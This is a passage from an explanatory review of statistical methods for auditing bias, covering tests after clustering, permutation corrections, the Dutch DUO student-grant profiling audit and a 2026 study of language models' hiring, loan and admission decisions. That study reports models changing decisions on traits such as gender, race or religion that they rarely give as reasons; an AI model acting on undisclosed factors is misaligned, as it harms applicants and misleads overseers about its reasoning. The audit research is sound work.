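Both methods assume that the analyst knows the covariance of the data, meaning how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In practice the analyst has to estimate it, and *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) shows that both obvious estimates make the test unreliable. K-means makes clusters as compact as it can, so the covariance within clusters is too small, and a test at the 5% level gave 16.1% false positives. The covariance of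 the whole data set is too large when real groups exist, because it includes the distance between them. With that estimate, the test found 18% of the real differences in one simulation, compared with 78% when it used the true covariance.

The new test redraws the items in the two clusters around the same overall average and with the same sample covariance, without estimating the covariance. It keeps the redrawn versions that give the same clusters and counts how often those clusters are at least as far apart as the real ones. In the same simulations, it had a false positive rate of 5.7% and found 99% of the real differences. An ordinary test gave false positives in 85% to 100% of runs across the study.

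Chen and Gao also tried the test on text embeddings of drug reviews. They used k-means to sort 300 reviews, 100 each of drugs for depression, birth control and acne, into three clusters, which largely matched the three conditions. The new test gave a p-value of 0.005 or less for the difference between each pair of clusters. They then used k-means to split 75 negative reviews of birth control drugs into two clusters. An ordinary test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ for this arbitrary split, while the new test gave 0.14.

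### How far this fits an embedding of names

The 2026 test works only if the two clusters together have at least two more items than the vectors have coordinates. Every pair of clusters in w2v meets this condition, since the vectors have 300 coordinates and even the two smallest clusters, F6 and F9, have 442 names between them. In a model with 768 coordinates, that pair would be too small, and the auditor would first have to reduce the number of coordinates, as Chen and Gao did for the reviews, from 384 to 20. They derived the reduction from other reviews so that it did not depend on the data they were testing.

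The test also assumes that the items are independent and normally distributed, and that the analyst either chose the pair of clusters in advance or tests every pair. Chen and Gao found that moderate departures from normality did little harm after k-means, but they left dependent items to future work. Names in an embedding are clearly dependent, because one training run on one body of text produced all their vectors.

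Even if the assumptions held, a significant result would show only that two clusters are distinct, which an audit doesn't require. Comparing older women's names with younger women's may be reasonable even if there is no sharp boundary between the two groups. The test is most useful for checking whether k-means has split a uniform group in two. For example, F1 and F2 are both 98% female and more than 80% White, so an auditor might want to know whether they are separate groups before naming them separately.

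Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, give a related test that corrects for clustering when comparing a single measurement. They simulated items with ten correlated measurements and two real groups that differed in only two of them. After k-means, an ordinary test also tended to find differences in the other eight. A name's closeness to a fixed set of words can serve as the measurement, since for vectors of length one it is a weighted sum of the name's coordinates. An auditor could therefore use the corrected test to compare two clusters' closeness to "robbery", within the same limits.

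### When splitting the names works

Splitting does work when the test concerns an outside variable. The auditor clusters half the names and uses their demographic records to choose a hypothesis, for instance that the cluster closest to crime words has an unusually high Black share. The auditor then assigns each remaining name to the nearest cluster and tests only that hypothesis on their records. Those records influenced neither the assignment nor the choice of attribute, so it doesn't matter how many attributes the auditor examined in the first half. The Dutch student-grant audit in the next section also split its data.

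However, testing on half the names makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large, and F9 would have only about 62 names left.

Splitting the names also does not guarantee that the two halves provide independent evidence. Suppose the training text contains thousands of articles about one trial with six defendants. Their names will all move closer to crime words, and a random split will probably put some of them in each half. The association found in the first half will then appear in the second, although both reflect the same trial. Spelling variants such as Latisha and Latesha cause a similar problem, because they tend to have similar vectors and belong to similar people. Keeping variants in the same half helps with that problem, but only an embedding trained on other text can help with the trial.

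### A shuffle that repeats the naming

Auditors who have too few names to set half aside can use all of them and include the search in the test. They do this by repeating the whole selection on randomised data, as UBE does for words, but with demographic records. No published audit of an embedding appears to use exactly the procedure below, but its parts are standard.

1. List every group name under consideration, the word sets, and the statistic. A suitable statistic is the difference in average closeness to a word set between the names in a group and all other names, divided by its standard error.
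2. Calculate the statistic for every group and word set, and record the largest value.
3. Shuffle the demographic records across the names. Keep each record whole, so that sex, birth year and race stay together, and leave the vectors and clusters as they are.
4. Repeat the naming and the selection with the shuffled records. If the groups consist of clusters, recalculate each cluster's demographic figures and apply the same naming rule. Record the largest value again.
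5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for instance 9,999.
6. Count the shuffles whose largest value is at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

In the invented example below, eight names cover every combination of two sexes, two generations and two races. An algorithm puts names A to D in one cluster, and the auditor notices that this cluster is closer to crime words and that all four names are Black.

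| Name | Closeness to crime words | Sex | Generation | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | female | older | Black |
| B | 0.08 | male | younger | Black |
| C | 0.07 | female | younger | Black |
| D | 0.06 | male | older | Black |
| E | 0.03 | male | older | white |
| F | 0.02 | female | younger | white |
| G | 0.01 | male | younger | white |
| H | 0.00 | female | older | white |

The Black names average 0.075 and the white names 0.015, a difference of 0.06. Women and men have the same average, and so do the two generations. Each group has four names, so the plain difference in averages can serve as the test statistic.

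There are 70 ways to choose which four records go to names A to D. If the auditor had decided in advance to test whether Black names are closer to crime words, only one of the 70 would give a difference as large as 0.06, and the p-value would be 1/70, or 0.014. But the auditor would have been just as ready to call the cluster white, female, male, older or younger. In six of the 70 ways, the four records share a race, a sex or a generation, and the largest difference is again 0.06. The p-value that allows for the search is therefore 6/70, or 0.086, so the association is not significant at the 5% level.

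With real data, step 4 has to repeat every choice the auditor made after seeing the records. An auditor who searched all 64 word categories before choosing crime must search all 64 again after every shuffle. The words UBE selected for each cluster can stay the same, because UBE selected them without using the records.

A naming rule with a threshold of twice the average Black share will name hardly any w2v clusters Black after a shuffle. If the statistic is set to zero whenever no cluster is named after a group, almost any association of a cluster named Black in the real data will look significant. That would show only that the cluster's racial composition is not due to chance. The auditor should therefore calculate the statistic for every possible group from the individual names' records, whether or not the rule names a cluster after that group.

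A significant result also does not show which attribute matters. F11 is also mostly male, and an embedding may place men's names of every race closer to "aggravated robbery". To test for a difference by race at a given sex and age, the auditor can shuffle the race figures only among names of the same sex and decade of birth. If the difference is no longer significant, sex or age may explain it, although smaller groups also make a real difference harder to detect. Name frequency also matters, because rare names have less reliable vectors and are more often missing from the records.

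### Which claim each correction supports

The shuffle limits the family-wise error rate, as a Bonferroni correction does. In the example both give 6/70, since Bonferroni multiplies 1/70 by six. The results differ when group names overlap. If the auditor adds a second source of race figures that closely matches the first, Bonferroni adjusts for another full set of tests, while the largest value in each shuffle hardly changes.

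Neither correction shows how large a difference might be. For audits of predictive models, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds on disparity that hold for all groups at once. They repeatedly resample the test cases with replacement, and each time record the largest departure of any group's measured disparity from its original value. The 95th percentile of these maxima sets the margin of error for all the groups. The departures have to be rescaled by group size because estimates for very small groups vary widely and would otherwise dominate the maxima.

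Simultaneous confidence bounds suit late naming well. If all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence, the auditor can look at the results, pick any group from the original collection and report its bound without further correction. The collection can be very large, but groups cannot be added to it later.

Cherian and Candès recommend simultaneous bounds for certifying that a model performs acceptably for a group. To flag groups with a problem, they instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, because they consider a false alarm less serious than a false assurance. They examined 58 groups defined by race, sex and age in data on 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. A group counted as having a problem if COMPAS wrongly labeled its members high-risk at a rate more than 5 percentage points above average. They set the limit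 on the false discovery rate at 10%.

| Method | Claim it supports | Can the auditor choose one group afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, or the largest value in each shuffle | With 95% confidence, none of the reported associations is false | Yes |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | On average, at most 5% of the reported associations are false | No, the 5% applies to the full list |
| Simultaneous bounds | With 95% confidence, every group's disparity lies within its stated bound | Yes, from the original collection |

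Two papers from 2026 replace the repeated sampling with empirical likelihood, a method that gives each case its own weight and measures how far the weights must move from equal to fit a proposed disparity. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* that this is much faster and more accurate. But they issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence region includes zero disparity. That is a poor standard because having less data widens the region, which makes the certificate easier to get.

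Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) use a better criterion in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*. The auditor states in advance how large a disparity is tolerable, and the method declares a violation only if the lower bound on the disparity exceeds that limit. A lower bound between zero and the limit means that a disparity exists but may be tolerable. A more sensitive version, meant for early warnings, misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. "Certification" here means confirming a violation, while for Cherian and Candès it means confirming adequate performance, so readers should check which meaning a paper uses.

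Tang, Xie and Zhu combine their test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure only for groups that do not overlap, so their guarantee does not cover an audit that reports on both women and Black women. All three papers also assume that cases are independent, which is reasonable for a sample of defendants but doubtful for names that share an embedding. An auditor of names should therefore treat such bounds as approximate.

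### Why the name is the unit of analysis

The sample size for a claim about a group of names is the number of names the auditor examined, regardless of how many measurements were taken for each. With modern models, an auditor can easily place a name in hundreds of sentences and get a vector from each one. But all the vectors for "Jamell" share whatever is peculiar to that name in the model.

Suppose an auditor compares two groups of 20 names and scores each name in 500 prompts. Both groups have the same true mean, but individual names vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the scores for a single name vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 1. An auditor who treats the 10,000 scores in each group as independent will find a significant difference at the 5% level about 66% of the time. With 5,000 prompts per name, the figure rises to about 89%. More prompts make each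 name's average more precise, but each group still has only 20 names.

The simplest solution is to average all the scores for a name before testing. Ono and colleagues do this when running the WEAT on models that give a word a different vector in every sentence. They combine the fragments a model splits a word into, then average over up to 20 sentences, so each word has one vector and counts once. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) uses 1.9 billion data points from 16 models, but it also calculates an average score for each politician, country or company. Its comparison of left-wing with right-wing politicians therefore has a sample of 984 people, which is still large.

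Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that the WEAT and similar measures treat averages as if they were raw data. One of the data sets they examine compares 15 words connected with religions, such as "rabbi" and "quran", with 11 stereotype words, giving 165 distances. Averaging over the stereotype words hides how much they differ, so a few unusual words can produce a result that looks reliable. In their simulations, such measures often indicated a bias in data generated without one.

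One proposal is a hierarchical model that estimates the variation between individual words as well as the overall association. It also adds neutral words for comparison, because words about people may lie closer to any group of people than words about objects do. On three embeddings, this approach gave fairly wide uncertainty ranges and only modest differences between stereotypes and neutral descriptions of people.

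The objection is compatible with counting each name once, but it shows that the sample includes words as well as names. In a UBE cell with three crime terms, a test across hundreds of names can support a claim about those three terms. A claim about crime words in general needs many more terms, and the test has to account for variation among them.

If the auditor compares clusters instead of names, the sample is smaller still. Suppose that of the twelve w2v clusters, the one with the highest Black share is also the closest to crime words. If the demographic profiles were assigned to the clusters at random, this would happen one time in twelve, so the p-value is 0.083 even for a single attribute chosen in advance. Twelve clusters are too few to support a claim of association based on this match, even though they contain 6,340 names.

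### What counts as chance

A p-value depends on what the auditor randomises, and the three methods in this section and the Background randomise different things.

| What the auditor randomises | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|
| Which names belong to which group (WEAT) | Two groups fixed in advance differ in their closeness to the words |
| How all the names are oriented relative to all the words (UBE) | A cluster's names and words are better aligned than random orientation would make them |
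| Which demographic record belongs to which name | The attribute is related to the names' closeness to the words |

Only the last of these tests concerns the records used to name a cluster, and it too can mislead if groups differ in more than their averages. Tang, Xie and colleagues point out that permutation methods assume the same distribution in every group. If one group has mostly rare names, its scores may vary more, and when the groups are also unequal in size, a permutation test of the raw difference in averages can have the wrong error rate. Dividing that difference by a standard error that allows for unequal variances largely solves this in large samples.

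Random rotation has a different weakness. It treats every direction in an embedding as equally likely, but real embeddings are often anisotropic, meaning that their vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the same 10 of 300 directions contain half of the variation in both names and words. Unrelated names and words will then produce scores about 2.8 times as large as they would after a random rotation, because the rotation moves the names' variation into directions in which words hardly vary. UBE subtracts the average vectors, which removes any direction that all names share but leaves the uneven spread.

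The resulting p-values would be too small. Nobody appears to have checked how much this affects the published UBE results. It is one of several possible reasons for GloVe's many significant associations.

One remedy is whitening, which rescales an embedding so that its vectors vary equally in all directions. When Ono and colleagues recalculated WEAT results after whitening, twelve lost their significance and ten gained it. Eight of the twelve came from tests comparing European American with African American names. Whitening can also reverse a result. In the original GPT-2 vectors, weapons were closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, the effect size was 1.05, with musical instruments closer to pleasant words, as expected.

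Whitening does not improve every embedding. In GPT-2 it raised the correlation between cosine similarity and human judgments of how related two words are from 0.26 to 0.62, which is strong evidence that the original cosines were distorted. In word2vec the correlation fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66, yet 3 of the 10 WEAT results changed. Neither version of an embedding like that is clearly right, so an auditor should report both. Whitening also changes the distances between names, which can change the clusters, so the auditor has to make this choice before clustering.

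### Repeating the test in a second embedding

The auditor can use a second embedding to test the association without searching. They keep the same names, groups and words, and run a single test at the 5% level. Clustering again would defeat the purpose, because the new clusters would need new labels. GloVe might have no cluster comparable to F11, but the auditor can still compare the same individual names.

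Some associations hold up under such repetition. Ono and colleagues found men's names closer to career words and women's names closer to family words in both word2vec and GloVe, with effect sizes above 1.6 before and after whitening. Word2vec was trained on news articles and GloVe on Wikipedia and a news archive, so the association is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one body of text.

A repetition adds more evidence when the training texts differ more. Two embeddings trained on the Web may have been trained on many of the same pages, including those about the trial with six defendants. If both audits take their race figures from the same mortgage applications, they will repeat any error in those figures, so a wrong group name can replicate perfectly. A failed repetition is ambiguous, since the association may be real in one body of text and absent from the other. The auditor can still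 report the association, but only as a finding about the first embedding.

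## A case in which the group could be checked: the Dutch student-grant audit

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examined an algorithm for detecting misuse of student grants. They clustered more than 200,000 students by education, age and distance from their parents' home. Although they clustered student records rather than word vectors, the case is still useful for audits of embeddings because they could afterwards compare the clusters with official statistics on the students' origins. The cluster that the algorithm most often rated high-risk also had the largest share of students with a non-European migration background. The match is real, but the auditors could not have identified this group, or measured how differently the algorithm treated it, from the clusters alone.

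### The risk score

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. To decide whom to check, it gave each student a risk score between 0 and 180:

score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students generally received more points the younger they were and the closer they lived to their parents. The adjustment of 0 to 30 points depended on further age records. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

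For example, a 21-year-old who lived three kilometres from home received 65 points for distance and age. Without an adjustment, the score was 78 at the lowest vocational levels and 65 in higher professional education, both high-risk, but 52 at university. Nobody who lived more than 20 kilometres away could reach 60.

The formula did not include origin, but the factors it used were related to it. Students have a non-European migration background if they or at least one of their parents come from outside Europe. According to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), 63% of grant recipients at the lowest vocational levels had this background in 2014, compared with 13% at university. So did over 40% of those who lived within a kilometre of their parents. Age had the opposite effect, because older students more often had this background and the formula gave them fewer points.

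In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

### Splitting where the ratings vary most

Holstege and colleagues used Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering, a method that Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya developed for recommendation systems. It starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits a cluster in two. At each step it picks the cluster in which the bias measure varies most, skipping any it has already tried to split. Here the bias measure was whether DUO rated a student high-risk. If a share p of a cluster is rated high-risk, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at 50%, so the method picks the cluster whose high-risk rate is closest to 50%.

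The algorithm splits each cluster using k-modes, a version of k-means for categories. The centre of a cluster is the most common value of each characteristic, taken separately, and the distance between a student and the centre is the number of values that differ. The algorithm keeps a split if both halves reach a minimum size and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than the undivided cluster's. The undivided cluster's rate is an average of the two halves' rates, so the second condition always holds and only the minimum size can prevent a split. Holstege and colleagues chose that size by trying several values and keeping the one that best separated the ratings.

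UBE clusters names without using words, but this method uses the ratings to choose which clusters to split. Testing the clusters on the same students would therefore exaggerate the differences. Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters with 80% of the students and reserved the other 20% for testing. They assigned each reserved student to the nearest cluster centre and compared the high-risk rate in each cluster with the rate among all other reserved students. They used a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences between proportions, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of clusters.

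### Three clusters in 2014 and two in 2019

In 2014, 248,649 students received the grant. DUO could not rate 34,050 of them, mostly because it did not know where their parents lived. The other 214,599 formed three clusters.

| Cluster | Students | Typical members | Rated high-risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
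| 2 | 123,203 | Many students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | Many vocational students living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

The figures in the last column are estimates because Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, provided students' origins only as totals for each combination of education, age and distance. All students with the same combination are in the same cluster, so Holstege and colleagues could combine these totals for each cluster. The estimates should therefore be close to exact counts, apart from rounding and missing figures for very small groups.

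Among the reserved students, DUO had rated 49.5% of cluster 3 high-risk, compared with 14.0% of the others. Cluster 2 differed from the rest by only 2 percentage points, but the p-value was still about 0.000002. With more than 40,000 students in the test, almost any difference would be statistically significant.

The team repeated the analysis for 2019, when new students could receive the grant only in vocational education. This time the method found two clusters, with high-risk rates of 17% and 46% and non-European shares of 14% and 36%. The published test results mistakenly give the difference between the high-risk rates, 17.29% and 46.34%, as −22.19 percentage points instead of −29.05. The −22.19 figure is the same as the one for cluster 1 in 2014, so somebody probably copied it by accident.

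### What the simulations support

Holstege and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with five groups, 1,000 observations and two characteristics, running each simulation 1,000 times. When the bias measure had the same average in every group, the clusters still differed substantially in the data used to form them, but not in the reserved data. When the groups did differ, the difference usually showed up in the reserved data too, though slightly less often than in the data used for clustering.

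Without the Bonferroni correction, far more than 5% of the runs with no true difference produced at least one significant cluster. The correction brought the rate down to 5% or less but made the test miss more real differences.

In another simulation, the researchers trained a model to predict an outcome from unrelated characteristics. Such a model always picks up a few chance correlations, so its predictions are slightly higher for people with certain characteristics. Clusters based on those characteristics then have different average predictions, even in held-out data, and the difference is often significant in a t-test. A permutation test avoids this false positive by repeatedly shuffling the outcomes, refitting the model and recording how much the clusters' predictions differ, which shows how large a difference chance correlations alone would produce. The false positives largely disappeared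 when the researchers measured the model's accuracy instead of its predictions.

The Dutch ratings have a related problem, because DUO calculated them from the same characteristics that define the clusters. Holding out some of the data does not remove this dependence, and the same is true when an auditor tests the vectors that formed a cluster. A rule that favours university students will produce a lower high-risk rate in a cluster of university students, whichever fifth of the data the auditor holds out. The difference is real, but its tiny p-value adds little to what DUO's table of points already implies. Shuffling would not help, because DUO's rule is a fixed table that nobody can refit.

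### A check, not a search

The question about migration background predated the study by Holstege and colleagues, who did not search a list of demographic attributes for one that fitted their clusters. In 2023 journalists reported that 97% of court cases about alleged misuse of the grant involved students with a migration background. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government whether this figure was correct. DUO then commissioned a study from Algorithm Audit, a foundation where several of the paper's authors work.

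At first, investigators had to guess students' origins. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024) describes findings based on neighbourhoods and on surnames that did not sound Dutch. In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied figures on the students' actual origins. The minister wrote that the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

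Migration background was already well established as the relevant attribute when Holstege and colleagues published their clusters, so their comparison avoids the errors that come with trying many attributes. For the same reason, the audit does not show whether someone who started with the clusters would have thought of migration background.

The agreement between the clusters and the statistics is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the non-European shares had nothing to do with the ratings, three clusters would still rank in the same order on both measures one time in six, and two clusters, as in 2019, would do so half the time. The convincing evidence of bias comes from comparing the groups of students directly.

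### Most of the high-risk cluster was outside the group

About 59% of the students in cluster 3, or roughly 20,700, had a Dutch or European background, so under a majority rule the cluster would be named after them. If the rule instead requires twice the average share, whether the cluster qualifies as non-European depends on which average is used. Among the students DUO could rate, 19% had a non-European background, so the threshold is 38% and cluster 3 qualifies. Among all grant recipients the share was 22%, which raises the threshold to 44%, and the cluster doesn't qualify.

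In 2019, students with a non-European background made up 36% of the high-risk cluster but 39% of all grant recipients, so they were slightly underrepresented in the cluster that was supposed to represent them. This happened because 71% of the students DUO could not rate had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit explains that refugees and other immigrants are more likely to have parents whose address, or even identity, the authorities do not know.

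A description of cluster 3 also leaves out most of the people it is meant to describe. The 2014 figures imply that only about 35% of the rated students with a non-European background were in cluster 3, while about half were in cluster 2 and the rest in cluster 1.

### From a gap between clusters to a gap between groups

The high-risk rates of clusters 3 and 1 differ by 47 percentage points (50 − 3), and their non-European shares by 31 points (41 − 10). It is tempting to conclude that the difference in origin explains the difference in ratings. If it explained all of it, the gap between the two groups of students would have to be

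47 / 0.31 = 152 percentage points

This is impossible, because a rate cannot be below 0% or above 100%. Even if DUO had rated every student with a non-European background as high-risk and nobody else, the difference in origin would account for only 31 of the 47 points. The same calculation for 2019 gives 29 / 0.22, or 132 points.

The clusters differ in more than origin, which violates an assumption of the dilution formula for mixed clusters. Cluster 1 consists entirely of university students, most of whom lived far from their parents, and DUO gave them low scores regardless of origin.

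According to Algorithm Audit, DUO rated 42,800 students high-risk in 2014, and 36% of them had a non-European background. The table shows the actual gap between the group and everyone else, both among the students DUO could rate and among all grant recipients. The percentages are calculated from the published totals.

| Year and population | Non-European background: high-risk | Everyone else: high-risk | Ratio |
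|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, students DUO could rate | 37% | 16% | 2.3 |
| 2014, all grant recipients | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
| 2019, students DUO could rate | 48% | 34% | 1.4 |
| 2019, all grant recipients | 29% | 30% | 0.95 |

Among the students DUO could rate in 2014, the gap was thus 21 percentage points. With a gap of this size, a 31-point difference in origin between two otherwise similar clusters would produce a difference of only 6.5 points, about a seventh of the difference observed.

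Cluster figures can also make the gap look too small. Suppose an auditor knew the mix of origins in each cluster but assumed that all students in a cluster had the same chance of a high-risk rating. The estimated rates would be 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for everyone else, a gap of 10 points instead of 21. This method would miss about half the gap because students with a non-European background were also more likely to receive a high-risk rating than other students in the same cluster. One likely reason is that they more often lived near their parents.

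Without such an assumption, the published percentages for the three clusters are consistent with any gap from −25 points, if none of the high-risk students had a non-European background, to about +87 points, if as many as possible did. The percentages therefore don't establish which group was worse off.

Direct comparison is far better, but it also depends on a choice, in this case whether to include the students DUO could not rate. Algorithm Audit includes them and reports that students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk rating in 2014, and 0.9 times as likely in 2019. The unrated students, none of whom could count as high-risk, made up 41% of students with a non-European background in 2019 and 11% of everyone else. If they are left out, students with a non-European background again have the higher rate in 2019. The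 Dutch Ministry of Education's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) tells the minister that the 2014 and 2019 data lead to comparable conclusions, but for the risk ratings this is true only without the unrated students.

### What the clusters could have shown without the statistics

An auditor without official statistics could have reported that DUO rated half the students in a largely vocational cluster as high-risk, compared with 3% in a cluster of university students. That difference would have been a good reason to ask whether education belonged in the formula. The government later conceded that it did not, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024). But the auditor could have raised the same question by reading DUO's table of points. Clustering is more useful when an algorithm has many inputs or its rules are secret.

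The auditor could not have told from the figures for education, age and distance whether the cluster's members stood out because of their parents' income, their migration background or something else. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) concludes that DUO's profiling discriminated by both race and socio-economic status, and both descriptions may be right. The choice of description has legal consequences, because the Dutch equal treatment act covers origin but not type of education.

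The clusters also depended on the settings. In a first run on the same 214,599 students, Algorithm Audit set the minimum cluster size at 25,000. This run also produced three clusters, with high-risk rates of 3%, 21% and 53%. But the cluster with the highest rate contained only students at the higher vocational levels. Students at the lowest levels, who had the largest education factor and most often had a non-European background, were all in the other clusters. An auditor who used this run to describe the affected students would have left out those at the lowest levels.

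Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination and recommend it as a starting point for human experts. They also argue that it could have been used to examine DUO's checks for bias if the official statistics had not existed. It could have prompted an investigation, but because its clusters were built around the algorithm's ratings, it would have missed the largest disparity, which arose later, when DUO's staff chose by hand which students to check. In 2014, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be chosen as students of Dutch origin. Even among students rated high-risk, Algorithm Audit puts the ratio at 5.5. It found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced and suggests that their instructions, such as an exemption for student housing, may have contributed.

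## When a language model proposes the names

The auditors of the Dutch student grants already knew which group to check. An auditor who has only a cluster can ask a language model to suggest a name for it, which takes seconds and requires no population records. But this leaves the auditor without the fixed list of possible names that corrections for multiple testing depend on.

### An open-ended list of names

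An auditor who considers the 44 group names that combine sex, age and race can correct for all 44. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of sorting into fixed categories with a language model's freely written labels, which have an "unbounded range".

Suppose a language model is given a cluster's demographic figures and proposes the name "older working-class women". With slightly different figures, it would have proposed another name, and the auditor would have reported that one instead. The search therefore includes every name the model might have proposed, which nobody can count, even though the auditor appears to have made a single comparison.

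In principle, the auditor could avoid counting by shuffling the demographic records and asking the model to name every cluster again after each shuffle. With 12 clusters and 9,999 shuffles, that takes about 120,000 requests, which is affordable. But this works only if the prompt gives the records without the people's first names. If the prompt includes "Dashaun" and "Jamell", the model will probably suggest Black men whatever the shuffled records contain.

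Another solution is to use a closed list of attributes. *StereoTales* (2026) asks language models for short stories about a character with one specified attribute, such as a religion, and records which other attributes the models add. Its 19 attributes form 342 ordered pairs, so the size of the correction is known. However, the study cannot find stereotypes about attributes outside the list.

Earlier automatic labels came from dictionaries. Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, clustered words that were unusually common in texts about women or men and labeled each cluster with a broader term from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, labeled each cluster with its most frequent tag from a semantic tagging system and gave any cluster without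 a tag the label of its nearest neighbor. The cluster "interracial" was labeled as intimate and sexual relationships because its nearest neighbor was "lesbian, bisexual". Both teams chose the groups of people beforehand and labeled only clusters of words, so a bad label could misdescribe a stereotype but not the people it concerned.

### Proposing names before seeing any results

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose the attributes without showing it the audit's results. They examined how seven models from 2025 decide whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. They looked for characteristics that change a decision but that the model rarely mentions as a reason.

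1. An embedding model turns each application into a vector, and k-means sorts the vectors into ten clusters. The clusters only ensure a varied sample, and nobody names them.
2. A language model reads three applications from each cluster, 30 in total, without seeing any decisions. It lists characteristics that might influence a decision, which the paper calls concepts, and describes how to add each one to a text or remove it.
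3. Other models drop near-duplicates, write two versions of each application for every concept, and check samples of these pairs for unintended differences.
4. The audited model decides on both versions, and McNemar's test compares the cases in which the decisions differ.
5. A Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts sets the threshold for each test.

The table shows how many concepts survived the third step.

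| Task | Applications | Concepts proposed | Near-duplicates dropped | Dropped for flawed pairs | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 260 | 3 | 167 | 90 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 256 | 65 | 39 | 152 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 131 | 23 | 29 | 79 |

Before testing, the team also dropped any concept that a model gave as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers. For GPT-4.1, this removed 14 of the 90 hiring concepts. The other 76 each needed a p-value below 0.05 / 76, or 0.00066. The divisor can legitimately exclude the 14 because the team dropped them before anyone had measured their effects.

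The tests used between 766 and 2,500 applications per concept and found 52 significant effects, with an average size of 3.4 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 points higher when a sentence in the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. Each of the 21 combinations of model and task had its own 5% error rate, so at most about one of the 52 effects should be false on average.

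This procedure avoids several faults of late naming. The model that proposed the labels never saw the results, so it could not fit the labels to them. The correction covers every label tested, not just the successful ones. Because it is a Bonferroni correction, a reader can also pick out the gender results for one model and task without losing the guarantee.

The labels also have a more definite meaning than the group name of a UBE cluster, whose members share several characteristics. In this audit, two versions of a résumé differ only in, say, the first name and pronouns. The label describes an edit to a text, so it doesn't need a naming rule or race figures from mortgage applications. An auditor of a text embedding could use similar pairs to measure how an edit changes a résumé's closeness to a set of words.

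### Six labels for gender

Gender appears six times in the hiring results. Three of the labels are "Favors Male – Gender", "Favors male – gender" and "Favors Male – gender", which differ only in capitalization. The underlying edits differ more, with some swapping pronouns, some changing first names, and some inserting "male" or "female" before a job title.

For GPT-4.1, three of the six concepts had a significant effect, two did not, and the team excluded one because the model mentioned gender. Someone could therefore cite one of these results to report a gender bias in GPT-4.1, or another to report the lack of one. The repetition also means that the 52 effects represent fewer than 52 different biases. The paper breaks down the results for six of the seven models. Of their 49 effects, 22 concern gender, 21 concern race, ethnicity or religion, and only six concern language or tone.

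That concentration partly reflects the proposing model's prompt, which included instructions to imagine a "malicious or biased human" and to pay special attention to protected attributes. The tests are still valid, but they do not show that the audited models respond more to gender and race than to anything else.

Some labels also contradict the results. "Favors Male – Gender" has an effect of −5.0 points for Gemma 3 27B, meaning the model chose women more often. All 22 gender effects favour women, whatever the label. This mismatch is possible because the proposing model wrote the labels before the tests, which is the right order for an audit. But anyone who copies the label without the minus sign will report the opposite of the finding. A neutral label, such as "gender (male version minus female version)", would prevent this.

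### When the edit does not match the label

A label can also be narrower than the edit it describes. QwQ-32B preferred applicants with "Spanish language ability", but one edit with this label added that a teacher was "experienced in bilingual education", which is a qualification as well as a language skill.

Spanish may also signal ethnicity. To test this, Arcuschin and colleagues added other languages to 200 résumés and tested four models. Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French changed it by −0.5 to 2 points and German by −2.5 to 1. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests that the preference is not simply for people who speak a second language. But the evidence is weak because the comparisons are small and uncorrected, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the only model with the original finding.

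Even with the same label, the measured effect depends on how the edits are worded. When the team generated the edits for "Favors Female – Gender" three times, the effects on Gemma 3 12B were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. Across nine concepts, the effects never changed direction, and their standard deviation between versions averaged 0.64 points. An audit should therefore publish sample edits next to each label.

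### What a missing bias means

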